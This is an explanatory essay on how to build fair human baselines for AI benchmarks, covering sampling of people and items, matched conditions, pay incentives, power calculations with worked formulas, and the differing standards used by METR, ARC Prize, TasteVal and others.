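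In *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on sentences with one to six nested clauses. Without extended reasoning, accuracy fell from about 80% with one clause to between 24% and 52% with six. On sentences with three or more nested clauses, the models did better when the events were plausible than when, for example, a mailman seated a waiter. They evidently relied on what usually happens as well as on the grammar. Extended reasoning raised their accuracy but did not eliminate such errors.

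Whether training teaches an ability or reveals an existing one is a question for the Italian students too. Practice may only have accustomed them to the speed and the keys, in which case their scores reflect a grammatical ability they already had. Or the feedback may have taught them to watch the inner verb, which readers rarely need to do in sentences this complicated. Their near-chance answers on the first difficult sentences fit the second explanation better, although people still getting used to a fast task would also make more errors early on.

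Anyone who discounts Chinchilla's score because of the examples should therefore also discount the students' score because of the practice and feedback. If both practiced only on simple sentences and got no feedback during the test, their scores would show how well each handles nested sentences before learning from them. Giving both the same nested examples would show how quickly each improves.

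## What a fair human baseline requires

Whether a model beats people can depend on how researchers tested the people. For *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 100 people answered two-option questions about images under several viewing conditions. They got 66.9% right when they saw an image for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards, and 81.0% when they read the question first and could look for as long as they liked. Of 20 models that answered the same 960 questions, 13 beat the human score for brief viewing, but only 6 beat the score for unlimited viewing.

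Kang and colleagues also checked 101 papers that introduced benchmarks of this kind. Of these, 52 gave no human score, and another 28 gave one without saying how many people took part. Only one mentioned a time limit. Readers therefore can't tell how careful the procedures were. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2025 review of human baselines by Wei and colleagues found other common faults, including small samples of whoever was easy to recruit, different test items for people and models, and no estimates of uncertainty.

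*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting such details. It is meant for tests of whether AI models could help someone misuse chemistry or biology, but its requirements for human baselines would suit most benchmarks. The standard covers only reporting, so a poor baseline could meet it if it were fully described. A fair comparison also depends on how researchers choose the people and run the test.

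### A stated population

A report that claims "human level" performance has to specify which humans the model was compared with. Under the STREAM standard, it must give the number of people and their qualifications, including each expert's specific field. For full credit, it must also describe how the researchers recruited them, because experts who all come from one research group may not be typical of their field.

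Even a precise job title doesn't show how well a programmer knows the code being tested. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared its own programmers with outside contractors on the same repairs to METR's code. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) report in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One repair took a METR programmer 5 minutes and a contractor 81, and both solutions were good enough to use unchanged. Most of the difference presumably came from knowing the code. A model that needed half an hour on that repair would be slower than one skilled programmer and much faster than the other.

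The term "the general public" can be just as vague. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes testing 458 people on puzzle games whose rules players have to work out themselves. The players varied in age, education and income, but all of them came to a testing centre in San Francisco, so they are not a representative sample even of American adults.

### The same items

People and models should answer the same questions, because one set may be easier than another. The use of different questions was one of the audit's main criticisms of SuperGLUE. Testing people on thousands of items is expensive, but researchers can test them on a sample and score the models on the same items. *RAIL* (2026), a benchmark for models that process sound, drew 640 items from about 6,000 and had 24 adults answer 100 each. It compared people with models on those 640 items and averaged both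 sets of scores in the same way.

A human baseline should not come from the same people whose answers decided which tasks to keep. For *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a benchmark of tasks meant to be easy for people, four people tried each of 315 candidate tasks and gave the right answer 80.3% of the time. The researchers then dropped every task that fewer than three of the four had solved. On the 136 tasks in the final version, the same people were right 90.8% of the time.

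The filter accounts for the whole increase, since accuracy was already 90.8% on the 251 tasks that passed it. Some of those tasks probably passed because four particular people happened to do well on them, so a new group would probably score somewhat lower.

### Matched instructions, tools and answer format

Researchers can often easily give people the same instructions as a model. In *GAIN* (2026), a benchmark of workplace decisions, seven crowdworkers judged each of 1,200 scenarios with the same instructions as the models. The only difference was that people answered by clicking a button and models answered in a structured format. ARC Prize also gave its players the same information that AI systems get.

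Examples are harder to match because a person can read the five examples in a model's prompt but not a whole fine-tuning dataset. Researchers can give the model fewer examples or report the score as a comparison between a trained system and untrained people. They can likewise reduce or report the difference when people are better prepared than the model, as they were in the nested-sentence test.

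The answer format can change scores by more than the difference researchers want to measure. When Kang and colleagues restored the original answer options, usually four instead of two, to 192 of their questions, human accuracy under unhurried viewing fell from 73.6% to 57.8%. A study that gave people two options and models four would heavily favour people.

Giving people and models identical materials can still put one side at a disadvantage. V\*, one of the benchmarks in *HumanVQA*, asks about small details in large photos. Its makers reported a human accuracy of 98.95%, but participants in *HumanVQA* got 60.6% even with unlimited time, probably because many details were too small to make out without zooming in, which the display didn't allow. Kang and colleagues recommend either allowing people to zoom or labelling the human score as limited by the display.

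Tools raise a similar problem. The people who tried the tasks in *Humanity's First Exam* had only pen and paper or a plain notepad, to match models tested without tools. In METR's study, people could not use AI assistance on most tasks, but they could on seven eight-hour research tasks. Kwa and colleagues note that this may have raised the human scores on those seven.

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, recommend giving people and AI systems the same access to external tools. They also recommend testing each system with its built-in tools, since that is how people will use it. These recommendations are hard to combine because a system's makers would count a built-in calculator as part of the system, but a person with a calculator is usually considered to have outside help.

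### Adequate time and pay

People who are hurried or bored will score below their ability, and a model will look better than it should in comparison. McCaslin and colleagues point out that in tests of dangerous capabilities, this could make a model seem more dangerous than it is. Their standard requires reports to state how much time people had. For full credit, reports must also state how much time people used and what motivated them to do well. Declerck and colleagues compare properly training and paying people with the effort that developers put into improving their systems.

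How people are paid matters as well as how much. METR's contractors earned bonuses for completing tasks and for working faster than others. A contractor who found a task difficult could often earn more by making a quick guess or by giving up and starting another one. Although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task, their success rate fell to 50% on tasks that take about an hour and a half. Kwa and colleagues consider the hour-and-a-half figure artificially low.

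They therefore estimated the length of each task from successful attempts alone. On the longer tasks, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. Leaving out the failures creates its own bias, because the average omits people who would have needed more time. The tasks then seem shorter than they are, so the models that complete them look less capable.

ARC Prize paid its players about $130 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they solved. The bonus gave players a reason to solve games, but a player stuck on a hard game might still have earned more by moving on to an easier one.

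### Enough items

Researchers can calculate in advance how many items they need. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends applying standard methods from statistics and experimental design to language model tests. Suppose people and a model both score around 90%, and the researchers want to detect a difference of 2 percentage points. By convention, they accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when none exists and want an 80% chance of finding a real difference of this size (80% power).

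If people and the model answer separate random samples of items, each side needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)) / d²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies and d is the difference to detect. The numbers 1.96 and 0.842 come from the 5% risk and the 80% power. With both accuracies near 0.9:

n = 7.85 × 0.18 / 0.02² ≈ 3,530

Detecting a 1-point difference would take four times as many items, about 14,000 per side. With 100 items per side, roughly the number people answered on several SuperGLUE tasks, researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 12 points or more.

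Using the same items for both sides reduces these numbers. An unusually hard set of items lowers both scores, so much of the luck in choosing items cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. If r is the correlation between human and model results across items, the number of shared items needed is:

n = 7.85 × 0.18 × (1 − r) / d²

| Correlation (r) | Items that only one side gets right | Shared items needed |
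|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 3,530 |
| 0.25 | 13.5% | 2,650 |
| 0.5 | 9% | 1,770 |
| 0.75 | 4.5% | 880 |

Even with no correlation, sharing questions halves the number to write, from 7,060 to 3,530. With a correlation of 0.5, it also halves the number each side has to answer. The correlation is usually unknown beforehand, so researchers would have to estimate it from a small trial.

*Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (2026) compared language models on 80 shared items, and pairing the results item by item made the smallest detectable difference 41% smaller. Separate samples would have needed almost three times as many items to detect the same difference. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala warns that a common shortcut for planning paired tests gives only half the number of items needed when scores are close, and that widely used software makes the same mistake.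 For a correlation of 0.5, the shortcut would suggest about 880 items instead of 1,770.

### Enough people

These calculations cover only the error from sampling items. If the claim is about a population, sampling people adds another error, which extra items don't reduce. For example, if individual accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 points, the average of k people has a standard error of 5 / √k points from sampling people alone.

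To detect a 2-point difference with 80% power, the total standard error can be at most 2 / 2.8, or about 0.71 points. That takes at least 49 people, even if each answers an unlimited number of items. With 100 people, the choice of people contributes 0.5 points of standard error, and the number of shared items needed at a correlation of 0.5 rises from 1,770 to about 3,500. Each person could answer a different 35 of these items instead of the full set.

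Few studies have this many participants, so most can support claims only about larger differences. Under the same assumption, a sample of 24 adults, as in *RAIL*, would have a standard error of 1 point, not counting any error from the choice of items.

### Uncertainty on both scores

A report should give a range for the human score as well as the model's, because either could be high or low by chance. The STREAM standard requires summary statistics for both and, for full credit, a measure of uncertainty for the human score. The usual formulas for calculating these ranges can be unreliable, and Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, advise against relying on them for tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

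Statistical ranges also leave out the effects of researchers' decisions. METR combines the times of several successful attempts with a geometric mean, which gives less weight to very long ones. METR (2026) reports that an ordinary average would have made the times about 25% longer. It also notes that the best engineers would have been faster than the professionals it hired. Researchers can show how much such decisions matter by repeating the analysis with reasonable alternatives.

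### Individual answers

Publishing each person's answers lets others recalculate the human score. Declerck and colleagues point out that it also shows the gap between the best and worst annotators and, together with information about each person, helps explain why people disagree.

ARC Prize published step-by-step recordings of 342 human attempts at its 25 public games. Its main claim is that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people solved each one. However, only 145 of the 342 attempts, or 42%, succeeded. Both figures are fair, but someone who knew only the first might assume that most people can solve most of the games.

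Openness can conflict with keeping test items secret. ARC Prize released recordings for only 25 of its 135 games, because a recording shows how to solve the game. When a test's questions are hidden, researchers could still publish an anonymous record of which ones each person got right.

### What each baseline can show

Recent studies have compared AI with very different groups of people. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They exclude people with less schooling because many real tasks depend on knowledge that people usually gain through formal education. Each AI system would get a percentile for each of ten mental abilities, such as memory and reasoning, based on the share of the sample it outperforms. The paper's example profiles are hypothetical.

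METR's study used over 800 attempts by skilled professionals, which took 2,529 hours in total. Its purpose was to measure difficulty by time. A model's "time horizon" h is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Kwa and colleagues estimated it by fitting this curve to each model's results:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a task takes people, β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is 50%. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of about 110 minutes. By January 2026, METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. One weakness is that the times for most of the longer tasks are researchers' estimates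 rather than measurements of human attempts.

For *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), 24 experts from organisations such as OpenAI and the University of Oxford competed with models at designing machine learning experiments and interpreting the results. The researchers paid the experts to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the problem before they started. At least two experts tried each of the eight tasks, and the best attempt became the baseline.

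Taking the best attempt sets a higher standard than taking the average, and how much higher depends on the number of attempts. The best of two random attempts is, on average, at the 67th percentile of all such attempts, and the best of three is at the 75th. A model that matches the baseline is therefore better than a typical expert, but not necessarily as good as the best in the field. To reach the same result, the baseline needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing time for experiments as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

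ARC Prize used to measure efficiency against the second-best player on each level, but a single lucky choice could decide that baseline. After the benchmark's preview, it switched to the median player, which raised scores for both people and AI by about half a point.

Romero and colleagues want to measure AI against everyone in the world. They start with published results from school and reasoning tests, then ask a language model to estimate how a random person would do, given differences in age, schooling and health. If a share p of the world's population would solve an item, its level is:

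L = −log(p) / log(B)

With B set to 10, an item that one person in 100 can solve is at level 2. The method would place very different tests on one scale without testing billions of people. When Romero and colleagues used results from part of a sample to predict those of the whole sample, the best version of the method made only small errors. But they can't check the final estimates directly, because nobody has tested a random sample of humanity.

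| Study | People compared with AI | What a matching AI score would show |
|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | representative adults with secondary education | it outperforms a given share of them |
| Kwa and colleagues | skilled professionals new to the code | it completes half of the tasks that take them a given time |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | best of two or more experts per task | it experiments as efficiently as the best of a small group |
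| ARC Prize | median player on each level | it needs no more actions than that player |
| Romero and colleagues | estimated world population | it solves items that a given share of humanity could solve |

The same model could easily be above human level by one of these standards and below it by another. None of the standards is wrong, but readers can't interpret a headline claim of "human level" without knowing which one was used.

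### What no procedure can match

Careful procedures can equalise test conditions but not prior experience. Language models have processed far more text than any person, while people have years of experience with objects and other people that no text-only model has. Keeping test items private, as Burnell and colleagues recommend, prevents a model from having seen the answers but doesn't remove the advantage of having read thousands of similar questions. Unfamiliar games, such as ARC Prize's, probably reduce that advantage, but they test a narrower set of abilities.

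Researchers cannot match every resource at once. In *TasteVal*, models and experts had the same limits of 40 hours on a specialised chip and 120 hours overall. On average, a run by Opus 5.5 cost $282 and an expert's attempt cost $9,123. For the price of one expert attempt, the researchers could have run the model about 32 times and kept the best result. Giving both the same budget would therefore have favoured the model much more than giving them the same time did. Jaffe and Sherburn say that, for this reason, their results may understate what models can do.

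The resource to match depends on what someone wants to know. A company deciding whether to use a model cares about cost, and a psychologist studying how people and models learn would probably care more about the number of examples. Researchers can compare only some of these conditions, but they can state which were equal and give the figures for the rest.

### Testing people and AI together

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object to measuring progress mainly through contests between people and AI. They argue that benchmarks influence what developers build, so tests that reward beating people encourage systems that replace them. Such tests also give developers little reason to improve abilities that matter when AI works with people, such as asking good questions or admitting uncertainty. Kulveit and colleagues would rather measure how much better people do with an AI system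 than without it.

The AI system that scores highest alone is not always the best one for people to work with. Kulveit and colleagues cite research by Bansal and colleagues in which improving a system's own accuracy could make the human-AI team less effective, because people found it harder to predict when the system would be wrong. In another study they cite, non-experts produced work closer to expert quality when a language model commented on their drafts, but experts' work got worse when the model wrote most of the text.

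Recruiting people is much slower than running a model on a fixed set of questions, so Kulveit and colleagues propose three levels of testing. Developers would first test the system alone, then with simulated users, and finally, when it was close to release, with real people. They acknowledge that simulated users probably get less tired than real ones and make fewer of the usual human errors of judgement. They also want to keep tests of AI alone, which they say measure something different.

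That question still matters when a system will work with little supervision, or when the concern is what it could do without human help. Testing teams of people and AI still requires a human baseline. To show that a team does better than its members, researchers need scores for people alone, the AI alone and both together, preferably on the same tasks. Each score has its own uncertainty, and people who have done a task without AI can't then do it with AI as if it were new.

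*AppSci-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on building software for business users, but its "human baseline" measures people who could also use AI. Two people attempted each task, with a flexible limit of four hours, and they were allowed to use Claude Code, an AI programming assistant, with Claude Opus 4.8. On most tasks, the better of the two outperformed the agent running on the same model. The benchmark has no scores for people without access to AI, so the results can't show how much of that lead came from the people and how much from combining them with the model.
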